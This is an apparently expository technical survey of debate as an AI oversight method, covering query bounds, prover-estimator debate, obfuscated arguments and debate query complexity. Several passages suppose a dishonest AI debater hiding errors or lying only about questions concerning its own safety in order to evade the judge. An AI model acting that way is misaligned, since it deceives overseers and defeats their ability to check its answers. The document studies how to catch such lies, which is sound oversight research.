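The judge needs about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one challenge. At ten seconds per sample, one person would need 28 years of full-time work to provide them. The proof also requires the samples to be independent answers to the same question. Someone asked twice would probably give the same answer, so the judge would need about 20 million people.

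The number is so large because the judge must detect very small errors. With d = 150, the tolerance of 1/(4d) is one part in 600, or about 0.17 percentage points, whereas an opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of about three points. The number also rises quickly with K. For the majority-vote program with K = 2.5, r is about 124 million, and for K = 10 it is about two billion.

The judge could instead run the whole program once by asking people every question in it. If the program contains fewer than 20 million questions, this takes fewer queries than settling a challenge at K = 1. It is also slightly more reliable, because the program is right at least two thirds of the time and the debate only three fifths. Debate takes fewer queries for longer programs, since it still needs only 20 million whether the program contains a billion questions or a trillion.

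The constants are large for the honest debaters too. They estimate each probability from 192d² log(100T) predictions of human answers, or about 80 million per step for a program with a million steps. These predictions take no human time, but they do require computation.

These figures apply to the protocol as printed. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) announced a version of the main theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The constants in the Lean version differ from those in Figure 1, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust the Lean ones if unsure. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, explains that the Lean proof covers correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not memory or other computing resources. The Lean protocol also draws its random numbers from an outside source instead of the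 debaters.

The 20 million samples are therefore enough for the paper's proof, but they are not a minimum, because the proof uses a fairly loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, would give the same guarantee at that step with a sixth as many samples, which is still about 3.3 million.

### An argument that people could check

The 2023 theorems apply only to computations that a person could verify by reading a complete transcript of polynomial length. Nobody has to read the whole transcript, but the honest debater must be able to produce it, and a person must be able to judge every step. The 2018 theorem has no such requirement, because its debaters can argue about computations with exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted a narrower range of computations so that an honest debater with limited computing power could do the work.

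They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, and acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. An honest debater in this model has limited time but knows human judgement very well. The protocol still relies on that knowledge after training, when it no longer uses human feedback and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

A transcript of polynomial length may still be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. The model may answer a question in a few steps, but a justification that people could check might be about as long as the training dataset.

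To study this case, Brown-Cohen and Irving added a second oracle for things the debaters know and people do not. A program can break each of this oracle's answers into steps that a person can judge. Suppose Alice's argument has 10,000 steps, and each expands into another 10,000. The full transcript would have 100 million steps, but if Bob picks one step and Alice expands only that one, she has to write 20,000.

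This shortcut makes obfuscated arguments possible again. The second oracle can also answer "I don't know", so Alice can fill her argument with questions that neither debater can answer. She guesses the answers and gets one wrong. Bob may know there is an error without knowing which step to expand, and checking every one would take the 100 million steps the shortcut was meant to avoid.

### Human judgement as a black box

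The 2023 theorems represent a person as a black-box oracle. Designers can ask a person whether a contract clause is fair, but they cannot write down how people decide. A result relativises if it remains true when every party can consult the same oracle. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativises because the judge only has to ask the oracle about statements that the debaters make.

Shamir's theorem that a single prover can also reach PSPACE does not extend to questions that depend on human judgment. His proof rewrites logic as arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The verifier then tests the resulting polynomials at values other than 0 and 1. At x = 2 and y = 5, "x or y" comes to −3, which has no logical meaning but still helps the verifier expose a false claim. This works only for computations with a known formula.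 A person can judge whether a clause is fair, but can't answer the same question when one of the bits encoding the clause is 5.

A single prover also has no opponent to point out where it lied. Suppose an AI system claims that people would answer "yes" to each of a million questions, when they would answer "no" to one. A judge who checks 100 questions at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding that one. An honest opponent can name it, so the judge needs to check only that question. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover protocol can handle every computation of this kind, because the result may depend on every answer being correct.

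Chen and colleagues nevertheless managed without a second debater in two special cases. In the first, the computation is robust, meaning its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If it can tolerate errors in 1% of a million answers, a prover has to falsify more than 10,000 to change the output, and 500 random checks would have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. The full protocols also make the prover commit to a short summary of the answers at the start, so that it cannot alter earlier answers to suit later questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that designers could make tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people.

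In the other case, the black box computes a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier needs only one query. Engineers can encode a database as such a polynomial, but nobody has a comparable formula for human judgement.

Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. Definition 4.1 allows the dishonest debater unlimited time, so it does not require equal computing power. It does require the honest debater to follow its strategy and predict human answers well. Some of the single-prover protocols for robust computations also work against a prover with unlimited power. The most efficient one is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. It needs a constant number of rounds and, when the computation tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers, a number of queries proportional to 1/ε.

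## 2025 and 2026: debaters of comparable strength and arguments that tolerate small errors

The 2023 theorems protect an honest debater with limited computing power, but require it to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate, in which the debaters expand only one branch of an argument. Their protocol, prover-estimator debate, deals with obfuscated arguments by having Bob estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be wrong, which is easier than finding the flaw. But a true claim is sure to win only if Alice can support it with an argument that tolerates small errors. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument and proved that no protocol of this type can do much better.

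### How prover-estimator debate works

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A trusted source of randomness draws "yes" or "no" with that probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer. The debate then passes through d levels. At each level:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
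2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule combines the answers to the subclaims into a verdict on the claim, for example "true if every subclaim is true".
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, and the protocol draws a set of answers from them.
4. The rule turns these answers into a verdict, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said that Bob's earlier probability was too low, she earns the verdict minus that probability. If she said it was too high, she earns the probability minus the verdict. Bob loses whatever she earns.
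5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim at the next level.

At the bottom level, the judge compares Bob's last probability with a human judgement instead of a random draw. This is the only time the debate queries human judgement. If the question concerns part of a longer proof, a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies that part, so she cannot adapt it to the branch in dispute. The stakes rise by a constant factor with each level, and the final comparison counts the most.

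This changes the factoring example. When the number is 91, Alice again claims that no number from 2 to 9 divides it. Bob knows that one does, but neither of them can find it. He can now give probabilities for where it is instead of having to guess.

| Current claim | Bob's probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| 91 is prime | 0 |
| No number from 6 to 9 divides 91 | 1/2 |
| Neither 6 nor 7 divides 91 | 3/4 |
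| 7 does not divide 91 | 7/8 |

These estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice cannot expect to gain from the comparisons between levels. Suppose she says at the bottom that 7/8 is too low. She earns 1/8 if the number she has reached is not a divisor, which is true of seven of the eight numbers, and loses 7/8 if it is, so on average she earns nothing. She has also missed the opening reward, because Bob gave her answer a probability of zero. She would have earned it by admitting that 91 is composite.

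Alice could still profit if she secretly knew that the divisor was 7. She would steer towards other numbers and say each time that Bob's estimate was too low. To prevent this, Bob must be able to use any ability Alice has, so the theorem lets his strategy call on hers.

### Stability and the correction of July 2026

An honest Alice has the opposite problem. Suppose the number is 97, which is prime. Bob can insist that it is composite while giving each number from 2 to 9 only a one in eight chance of dividing it, so he is only slightly wrong about each number even though his conclusion is completely wrong.

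Stability limits how far small errors can add up in this way. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most e in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ times e. When a claim holds only if both of its halves hold, ρ is 2, so three such splits in a row can turn an error of 1/8 into an error of 1.

This definition comes from the July 2026 version of the paper. The first version measured errors differently, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and are now coauthors.

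The two definitions differ in which of Bob's probabilities must be accurate. Bob goes through the subclaims in order, and his probability for each may depend on the answers drawn for earlier ones. The original definition considered only estimates in which all these conditional probabilities were close to the truth. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities of each subclaim averaged over the possible answers to the others. This allows for a Bob whose errors come in clusters.

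Suppose a conclusion is true if a majority of 99 studies support it, and 66 of them do. To overturn it, at least 17 of the 66 would have to fail. If Bob gives each study an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that 17 or more fail is about two in a hundred million. But Bob could instead give a 19% chance that a randomly chosen group of 17 fails together. Each study is in the chosen group 17 times out of 66, so its overall chance of failing is still 5%. Bob's error about the conclusion is then 19%, almost four times his error about any single study.

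The original theorem assumed a ρ of one half, so errors shrank at each higher level of the argument. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion could change. Bob can let all the failures needed to overturn the conclusion happen together with probability e, which makes him wrong by e about both the subclaims and the conclusion. Errors may therefore grow at every level, so the stakes must grow too.

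### Theorem 6.1

The corrected proof multiplies the reward at level k by ρ^(−k), where k falls from d at the top level to 0 at the bottom. The opening reward is ρ^(−(d+1)). Theorem 6.1 has two parts.

*Completeness.* Suppose that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and that her arguments are ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then she has an honest strategy that, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, earns at least ρ^(−(d+1)) on average against every Bob, however powerful.

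*Soundness.* For every strategy Alice might use and every permitted error η > 0, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward at or below

(the fraction of questions she answers correctly) × ρ^(−(d+1)) + η.

His strategy is a circuit, a fixed network of simple operations, and each operation may call Alice's strategy. The circuit's size is at most proportional to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η².

Completeness holds because a dishonest Bob's errors show up in at least one comparison. Let e_d be his error about the original question and e_(k−1) his largest error about the subclaims at level k. An honest Alice always picks the subclaim with the largest error. At level k, Bob's earlier probability is wrong by e_k, and stability ensures that the new verdict is wrong by at most ρ times e_(k−1) on average. Alice therefore earns at least ρ^(−k)(e_k − ρe_(k−1)) at that level, and e_0 at the bottom. The intermediate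 errors cancel in the sum, leaving ρ^(−d)e_d. Bob's lie about the original question lowers Alice's opening reward by at most ρ^(−(d+1))e_d, which is no more than she gains from the comparisons.

The soundness proof constructs a Bob whose probabilities Alice cannot tell apart from the truth. It starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. If some test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his draws from the correct answers, the proof adjusts his probabilities to make that test less effective. This step-by-step correction is called online gradient descent, and a standard result about it limits the number of adjustments needed. Once no such test works, Alice can hardly do better than chance at saying whether Bob's estimates are too high or too low.

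Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could carry out this construction, because every adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large, so training would have to find him another way.

The theorem measures Bob's computation relative to Alice's. If Alice's strategy takes twice as much computation, each call Bob makes to it also takes twice as much, but the number of calls he needs stays the same. The theorem therefore still applies as AI systems become more powerful, provided both debaters improve together. The judge still makes one human-judgement query per debate.

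### The bound at depth 10

With ρ = 4 and ten levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of 4^(−11), or about one part in 4.2 million. The permitted error η must be smaller than this, since otherwise an Alice who always lied might earn just as much. The work Bob must do grows with 1/η², so it is of order 4^22, or about 18 trillion, not counting the other factors in the bound.

The factor 2^(3q) can be much larger still, because the proof has Bob write down a probability for every combination of answers to the q subclaims. It is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 10^89 for the 99 subclaims in the example of the studies. The theorem treats q as a constant, so this factor does not affect how the required computation grows as the argument gets deeper.

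Each additional level multiplies Bob's bound by about ρ² and the number of statements at the bottom of the full argument by q. For deep arguments, the bound is therefore lower than the computation needed to write everything out only if ρ² is less than q. This is true for ρ = 4 and q = 99, but because of the factor of 10^89, the bound is lower only when the argument is more than a hundred levels deep. Since the bound is an upper limit, a well-trained Bob might need far less computation.

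### Bob objects or picks a subclaim at random

The protocol of Li and colleagues uses no probability estimates and keeps the stakes fixed. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. She loses at once if her answers, combined by the agreed rule, do not support the claim. Otherwise, Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses, or pick a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it. After d levels, a person judges the last statement, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

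In Li and colleagues' example, an AI system has written a social science paper and must defend one of its statistical assumptions. The judge will accept the assumption if a majority of published studies are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of 99 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Even if Bob doesn't know which claims are false, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 26%, of finding one by picking at random.

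If Alice claims only 50 supporting studies, a single false one is enough to overturn the majority. Bob may have only a one in 50 chance of picking it, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive.

| Supporting studies Alice claims | False ones if the majority claim is false | Bob's chance of picking one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | At least 1 | At least 2% | 50 |
| 55 | At least 6 | At least 11% | 9.2 |
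| 60 | At least 11 | At least 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | At least 17 | At least 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | At least 31 | At least 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | At least 50 | At least 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which extends this calculation to any rule for combining answers. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight t_i ≥ 0 so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total of the weights.

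In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 a weight of zero. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so it weighs at least 1, and the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the total were lower, a random group of 17 would weigh less than 1 on average, so at least one sensitive block would weigh too little.

This number equals the ρ of the corrected stability definition. The smallest total weight equals the largest factor by which clustered errors can grow, by linear programming duality (a standard theorem about pairs of optimisation problems). The two protocols therefore accept the same arguments.

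If a conclusion requires every subclaim to be true, its sensitivity, ρ, equals the number of subclaims. A proof with 1,024 necessary steps has a ρ of 1,024 if Alice splits it all at once. If she splits it into halves ten times, ρ is 2 at each level, but multiplying across the levels gives 2^10, which is again 1,024. Li and colleagues' protocol therefore gives no advantage over checking each step of such a proof. It also does not help Bob find the hidden divisor of a 2,048-bit number. To show that a large number is prime, an honest Alice needs a less fragile argument than a list of numbers that do not divide it.

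### The chance of catching a false claim

Theorem 4.2 shows that if Alice's answer to the original question is false, she loses a debate with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever strategy she uses. The proof follows the false claim down through the levels.

Suppose Alice's current claim is false. Her answers to its subclaims must support it, or she loses immediately, but the correct answers would lead to the opposite conclusion. The subclaims she answered wrongly therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. All the weights together total at most ρ, because otherwise Bob would have objected. If Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking one that Alice answered wrongly. She must then defend another false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After d levels, the chance that she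 is defending a false statement before the judge, or has already lost, is at least ρ^(−d).

For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is one chance in 64. A lying Alice may win 63 out of 64 debates, so the protocol is useful only if the debate is repeated. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins every time, so a single loss shows that either her answer is false or her argument is too sensitive. Alice has less than a 1% chance of winning 293 debates in a row with a false answer. If each level has 99 subclaims, the full argument contains 99³ = 970,299 statements at the bottom level, and the judge sees at most 293 of them in those debates.

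Alice gains nothing from unlimited computing power in this protocol, and Bob needs much less ability than in the earlier ones. He must understand the argument's structure well enough to calculate the weights, but he need not judge whether any subclaim is true. The calculation is simple for a majority vote, but an arbitrary rule with 99 subclaims could have up to 2^99 sets to consider, so it matters that Li and colleagues assume a simple rule.

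A program with a random number generator could play this Bob, so his role is close to the random checks that Chen and colleagues used instead of a second debater. Li and colleagues note that if a computation tolerates errors in a fraction ε of its answers, its fractional block sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. Chen and colleagues need the whole computation to be specified at the start, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build the argument during the debate and let Bob check some subclaims more often than others.

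### Average and worst cases, followers and dominant strategies

The two protocols accept the same arguments but give different guarantees.

| | Prover-estimator debate | The October 2026 protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's task | Estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true | Check the sensitivity and pick a subclaim at random |
| Bob's strategy | May depend on Alice's | The same against every Alice |
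| Guarantee against false answers | On average over the questions | On every question |
| Solution concept | Stackelberg equilibrium, with Alice as leader | Dominant strategies |

An average over questions can hide lies about a small group of them. Suppose Alice answers a million questions and lies only about the 100 that concern her own safety. She is still right 99.99% of the time, so the soundness bound on her average reward is only slightly lower than if she had never lied. In the October protocol, she loses each debate about one of these lies with probability at least ρ^(−d). Brown-Cohen and colleagues present their result as a statement about incentives because the payoff of a single debate is only loosely related to whether the answer was correct.

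Theorem 6.2 shows that Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads and Bob responds. To keep wrong answers below 5% at depth 10, the proof requires each debater to be within 0.01 × 4^(−11), or about 2.4 billionths, of its best achievable payoff. By comparison, the last round's payoff can be as large as 1. The proof also requires Alice to be able to answer every subclaim and to have stable arguments on almost all questions.

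In keeping with this order of play, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates in which he has already adapted to her. They also suggest using Alice's average payoff to tell whether training has succeeded. At depth 10, this would require distinguishing a payoff of 4^(−11) from zero.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried such a schedule on questions about long passages, using language models with one to eight billion parameters. The estimator learned after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth. Neither improved reliably. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model contained subclaims that had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and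 the estimator gave all of them probabilities near one half.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn from, and do not regard it as a refutation of the protocol. The experiment is weak evidence about the theorem's equilibrium, because a prover that cannot split a claim into relevant parts does not meet the theorem's conditions. They also trained the estimator on a stronger model's judgments of whether subclaims were correct, instead of on its payoff in the game. Their shallow debates left little room for obfuscated arguments.

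When a debater has a dominant strategy, its best move does not depend on what the opponent has learned, but the debater may still be unable to discover that move. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who have to learn the judge's rule from verdicts. They construct problems that competing debaters can never learn to answer correctly, although cooperating debaters would learn after a constant number of mistakes.

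### The lower bound on queries

Li and colleagues also proved that the number of human-judgement queries cannot be much smaller than ρ^d, even when the checker's task is as easy as possible. In their proof, an honest Bob and the judge act as a single checker, which sees the complete tree of subclaims in advance and may ask Alice anything. Each human judgement the checker looks up counts as one query, whether Bob or the judge needs the answer.

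Theorem 5.1 applies to trees in which the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and a person is asked a different question for each statement at the bottom. For any checker that makes at most m queries, some change to the human judgements reverses the correct answer to the original question but alters the checker's probability of accepting it by at most mρ^(−d).

The case of the 66 studies, with only one level, shows why. If the checker examines m of them on average, a randomly chosen group of 17 contains an average of 17m/66 examined studies, so some group contains no more than this on average. Reversing people's judgements about that group would change the majority. The checker could notice only by examining one of its members, and the chance of that is at most 17m/66. With more levels, the same reasoning applies inside each subclaim, and the fractions multiply.

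A checker that is right at least 99% of the time, whichever set of judgements is real, therefore needs at least 0.98ρ^d queries. For ρ^d = 64, this is 63 queries, while the protocol uses 293. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each argument, not only to the hardest ones.

The bound depends on treating human judgement as a black box. A checker that could use relationships between judgements on different questions might need fewer queries. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted for this purpose. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about the structure of human judgement would help, or whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

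### Who does the work as arguments get deeper

The lower bound applies to the total number of queries made by Bob and the judge, so it does not conflict with the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the judge needs only one query. But the debaters have to work through the whole argument, and Li and colleagues point out that for a tree of subclaims, this takes time proportional to q^d, which is usually infeasible.

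The table compares the resources required for ρ = 4 and q = 99. The October protocol is repeated until a false answer has less than a 1% chance of surviving.

| Depth | Statements Alice writes out in the 2023 protocol | Judge's queries in the 2023 protocol | Subclaims Alice answers in the October protocol | Judge's queries in the October protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 | About 87,000 | 293 |
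| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1 | 2.3 million | 4,714 |
| 10 | 9 × 10^19 | 1 | 4.8 billion | 4.8 million |

At depth 10, the October protocol saves the debaters an enormous amount of work, but one person judging the debates full-time at ten seconds per query would need almost seven years. Each additional level multiplies the number of queries by four. The judge can handle three levels with 1,000 queries and eight levels with a million.

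In theoretical terms, this judge is no longer strictly fixed. The depth d of an argument usually grows with the logarithm of the question size n. If d is log₂ n, then 4^d equals n², so the number of human-judgement queries grows polynomially with n, whereas in the 2023 protocol it stays constant.

Repetition also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. Suppose a human judge answers 1% of the final questions wrongly, at random. An honest Alice then has about a 5% chance of winning all 293 debates. The designers could allow her a few losses, since at depth 3 she would lose about 1% of debates and a lying Alice at least 2.5%. At depth 10, the guaranteed difference between their loss rates is about one debate in a million, which would be almost impossible to detect among the judge's mistakes.

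Bob could take over most of the judge's work if he knew how people would answer. He would play the repeated debates with Alice, check each final statement against his own prediction, and call the judge only when he thought a statement was false. The judge would answer only one question, while Bob would make millions of predictions at depth 10. But the guarantee would again depend on Bob's knowledge of human judgement, which he does not need if a person judges every debate.

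## 2026: how much of a long transcript the judge must read

One human-judgement query may take a person a few seconds or a whole afternoon. In February 2026, eight months before Li and colleagues published their protocol, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured the judge's work in a much smaller unit, the bit. They defined the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the transcript, that a judge must inspect to decide the problem correctly by debate.

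The debaters are again computationally unbounded. They see the whole question, can compute anything and play perfectly, taking turns to write one bit each for as many rounds as the protocol specifies. The judge is deterministic and makes no mistakes. It can use what it has already read to choose which bit to read next, and it can do any amount of computation between reads, because the definition restricts only how much it reads.

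### Checking one gate

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one by a simple rule such as "and" or "or". The last gate's output is the answer. Everyone knows the wiring. Alice argues the answer is 0, and Bob argues it is 1.

Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob replies with the number of one gate. The judge reads that number, Alice's value for the gate, and its two input bits. Bob wins if her value does not follow from those two bits, or if he has picked the last gate and she has written 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins. If the true answer is 0, an honest Alice gets every gate right and Bob cannot win. If it is 1, she must write 1 at the last gate or get some gate wrong, and Bob can pick that gate. In a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits for Bob's number and three for the gate.

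For example, suppose the question is whether 1011 contains an odd number of 1s. Three gates can compute the answer by keeping a running result that flips whenever the next bit is 1. The correct gate values are 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is yes. Alice writes 1, 0 and 0, and Bob points to the third gate. The judge sees that the running result was 0 and the next bit is 1, but Alice didn't flip the result. This takes five reads, one more than reading the whole question. The same method takes 13 reads for a question of 1,024 bits.

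Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a game with a much shorter transcript. The debaters start at the last gate of a circuit made of "and" and "or" gates and walk back towards the question. At each "and" gate, Alice picks an input she says is 0, and at each "or" gate, Bob picks one he says is 1. They end at one bit of the question, which decides the winner. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus the final bit. For a circuit with a million gates in 1,000 levels, the debate is about 1,000 bits long and the judge reads 1,001 bits. If Alice instead writes out all million gate values, the judge needs to read only 23 bits.

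### The longest useful debate

A judge limited to ten reads always starts at the same place in the transcript. Its second read can be at either of two places, depending on the first bit, its third at any of four, and so on up to 512 possible places for the tenth. Across all possible debates, it can therefore read at most 1,023 places, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues round up to 2^10, or 1,024. In general, a judge with l reads can read at most 2^l places.

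This limits which questions the judge can decide, because the verdict cannot depend on a bit that the judge never reads. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge needs at least log₂ n reads. With ten reads, the answer can depend on at most 1,024 bits, so no debate, however long, would let the judge find out whether a string of 2,000 bits contains an odd number of 1s.

The same number limits the useful length of the debate. By Lemma 3, a judge with l reads gains nothing from more than 2^l rounds, or 1,024 for ten reads. Rounds the judge never reads could still affect what the debaters write later, but the proof shows that the honest debater can do without them. When the protocol skips such a round, the honest debater imagines that the opponent wrote 0, works out its own reply privately, and continues as if the round had taken place. It still wins because its strategy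 beats every opponent, including one who really did write 0.

The limit on how many places the judge might read covers the question as well as the transcript. With ten reads the limit is 1,023, so if the answer depends on 1,000 bits of the question, only 23 places are left for the debate.

Each extra read doubles the length of debate the judge can use. Twenty reads are enough for about a million rounds, and 30 for about a billion. If the number of reads stays constant as questions grow, making the debate longer eventually stops helping, no matter how strong the debaters are or how cleverly the judge reasons about what it reads.

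### Logarithmic reading and PSPACE/poly

The main theorem is that judges whose number of reads may grow in proportion to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly.

The suffix "/poly" means that the algorithm receives advice with each question. The advice depends only on the question's length n, and it can be only polynomially long. It need not be computable. For example, if all computer programs are numbered, the correct answer to every question of length n could be "yes" exactly when program n eventually stops. No algorithm can solve this problem for every n, but one bit of advice for each length is enough. Beame and Sabharwal (2004), in *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy*, note that even P/poly, the version with polynomial time instead of polynomial memory, contains problems that no algorithm can solve.

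The suffix is needed because debate query complexity allows a different judge for each question length. In the example, the judge for length n does not need to read anything, because its instructions already contain the answer. The theorem guarantees that a suitable judge exists at each length but does not show how to find it. For ordinary PSPACE problems, however, a designer can use a fixed rule to build the judge's circuit for any length.

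Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that logarithmic reading is enough for PSPACE/poly by modifying the debate from the 2018 theorem, whose judge reads everything. They express that judge's procedure as a circuit. After the debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The new judge checks only that gate, which is one step of the old judge's procedure. If the circuit has n³ gates, the new judge needs 3 log₂ n + 3 reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this technique cross-examination, although it does not involve questioning separate copies of a debater, as the 2020 proposal does.

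Repeating the trick does not reduce the reading further, because a judge with l reads may need a circuit with about 2^l gates, and pointing to one of those gates still takes about l bits.

The proof of the converse represents the judge's behaviour as a look-up table. For every sequence of bits the judge might have read so far, the table gives the next position to read or, at the end, the verdict. With 20 reads, there are about two million such sequences. When the number of reads is proportional to log n, the table is polynomially long and can serve as the advice. By Lemma 3, the debate is also polynomially long, so the problem is in PSPACE/poly.

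The table captures everything the judge does, so it can replace even a judge with unlimited computing power. If such a judge reads only a logarithmic amount of the transcript, it can decide no more problems than a judge that follows a table of polynomial length.

### Exponentially long transcripts

Debates can be much longer if the judge reads more. Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, put the circuit size for the hardest yes-or-no problem on n bits at about 2^n/n gates. The gate-checking protocol therefore works for every yes-or-no problem on n bits with about n − log₂ n + 3 reads, if Alice may write an exponentially long transcript.

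This saves the judge little reading, because with n reads it could read the whole question and, since the definition sets no limit on its computing power, work out the answer alone. For 100-bit questions, Alice would write about 10^28 gate values to reduce the judge's reading from 100 bits to 97. No protocol could save much more on every problem. A judge with 93 reads can follow fewer procedures than there are yes-or-no problems on 100 bits, so some of those problems need at least 94 reads.

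The long transcript saves the judge computation because checking a gate is trivial. But the circuits for the hardest problems have no simple pattern, so the judge would need a wiring diagram for 10^28 gates to know which two bits feed into the one Bob picked. Debate query complexity does not count the storage this diagram needs or the work of consulting it.

### Are 20 reads enough for a million bits?

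Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for a question of a million bits, the judge needs "only around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". Twenty is log₂ of a million, rounded up, which is the lower bound for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the question. But the number of queries their protocol uses depends on the size of the circuit.

For some problems the difference is small. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* gives circuit sizes for the judges of ordinary debates. For the game in which two players take turns setting switches, the size of the judge's circuit can be proportional to the length of the question. For a problem that takes S bits of memory to solve, the circuit has roughly S² gates, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a billion bits of memory, or 125 megabytes, that is 10^18 gates, and the judge makes 63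 reads.

The table shows how the protocol would perform on questions of a million bits. The last column assumes Alice writes a billion gate values per second.

| Problem | Gates | Judge's reads | Time Alice needs to write the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd? | 10^6 | 23 | 0.001 seconds |
| The switch game, at ten gates per bit of the question | 10^7 | 27 | 0.01 seconds |
| Any problem with a circuit of n² gates | 10^12 | 43 | 17 minutes |
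| A problem that takes a billion bits of memory | 10^18 | 63 | 32 years |
| The hardest problem on a million bits | 2^n/n | About 999,984 | Longer than the age of the universe |

Sixty-three reads is still very few for a transcript of more than 10^18 bits, and making the circuit a thousand times larger adds only about ten. But the number of reads depends on how complex the problem is, and in the last row it nearly equals the length of the question.

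The true minimum for many practical problems could still be close to 20 reads. Proving otherwise would be hard, because any problem that needs many reads must also need a large circuit. Proving that a problem in NP needs at least log₂ n + 6 reads (26 for a million bits) would imply that its circuits need at least 8n gates. The best such bound for any explicit problem is about 5n, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

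### Judges who flip coins

A judge that uses randomness and is allowed some errors cannot do much better. According to Theorem 13, if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, a judge with an error rate of at most one third needs at least log₂ n − 3 reads, which is 17 for a million bits.

The proof uses pairs of questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. For example, if two strings of bits differ only at position i, one has an even number of 1s and the other has an odd number. Alice argues as she honestly would about the first string, and Bob replies as he honestly would about the second. The resulting transcript could have come from a debate about either string, with Bob lying if it was the first and Alice lying if it was the second. The judge can find out which string it has only by reading bit i of the question.

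For any given sequence of coin flips, a judge with fewer than log₂ n − 3 reads can reach fewer than n/8 positions. Since i could be any position, the judge misses the decisive bit for at least seven eighths of them. When it misses the bit, it gives the same verdict on both strings and is wrong about one. Its overall error rate is therefore at least 7/16, more than one third.

Flipping coins also saves the judge few reads on any particular debate. By Theorem 14, a judge that makes q random reads can be replaced by one that flips no coins and makes fewer than q + log₂(2k + n) + 10 reads, where k is the number of rounds and n is the length of the question in bits. For a million-bit question and a million rounds, this adds at most about 32 reads.

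These results are compatible with the 1995 theorem of Condon and colleagues, in which a judge that can flip coins needs to read only a constant number of bits of the debate to decide any problem in PSPACE. The theorem limits only how much of the debate the judge reads, so the judge may also read the whole question. On a million-bit question, it could read all million bits and then a fixed number of bits from the transcript, and debate query complexity would count both.

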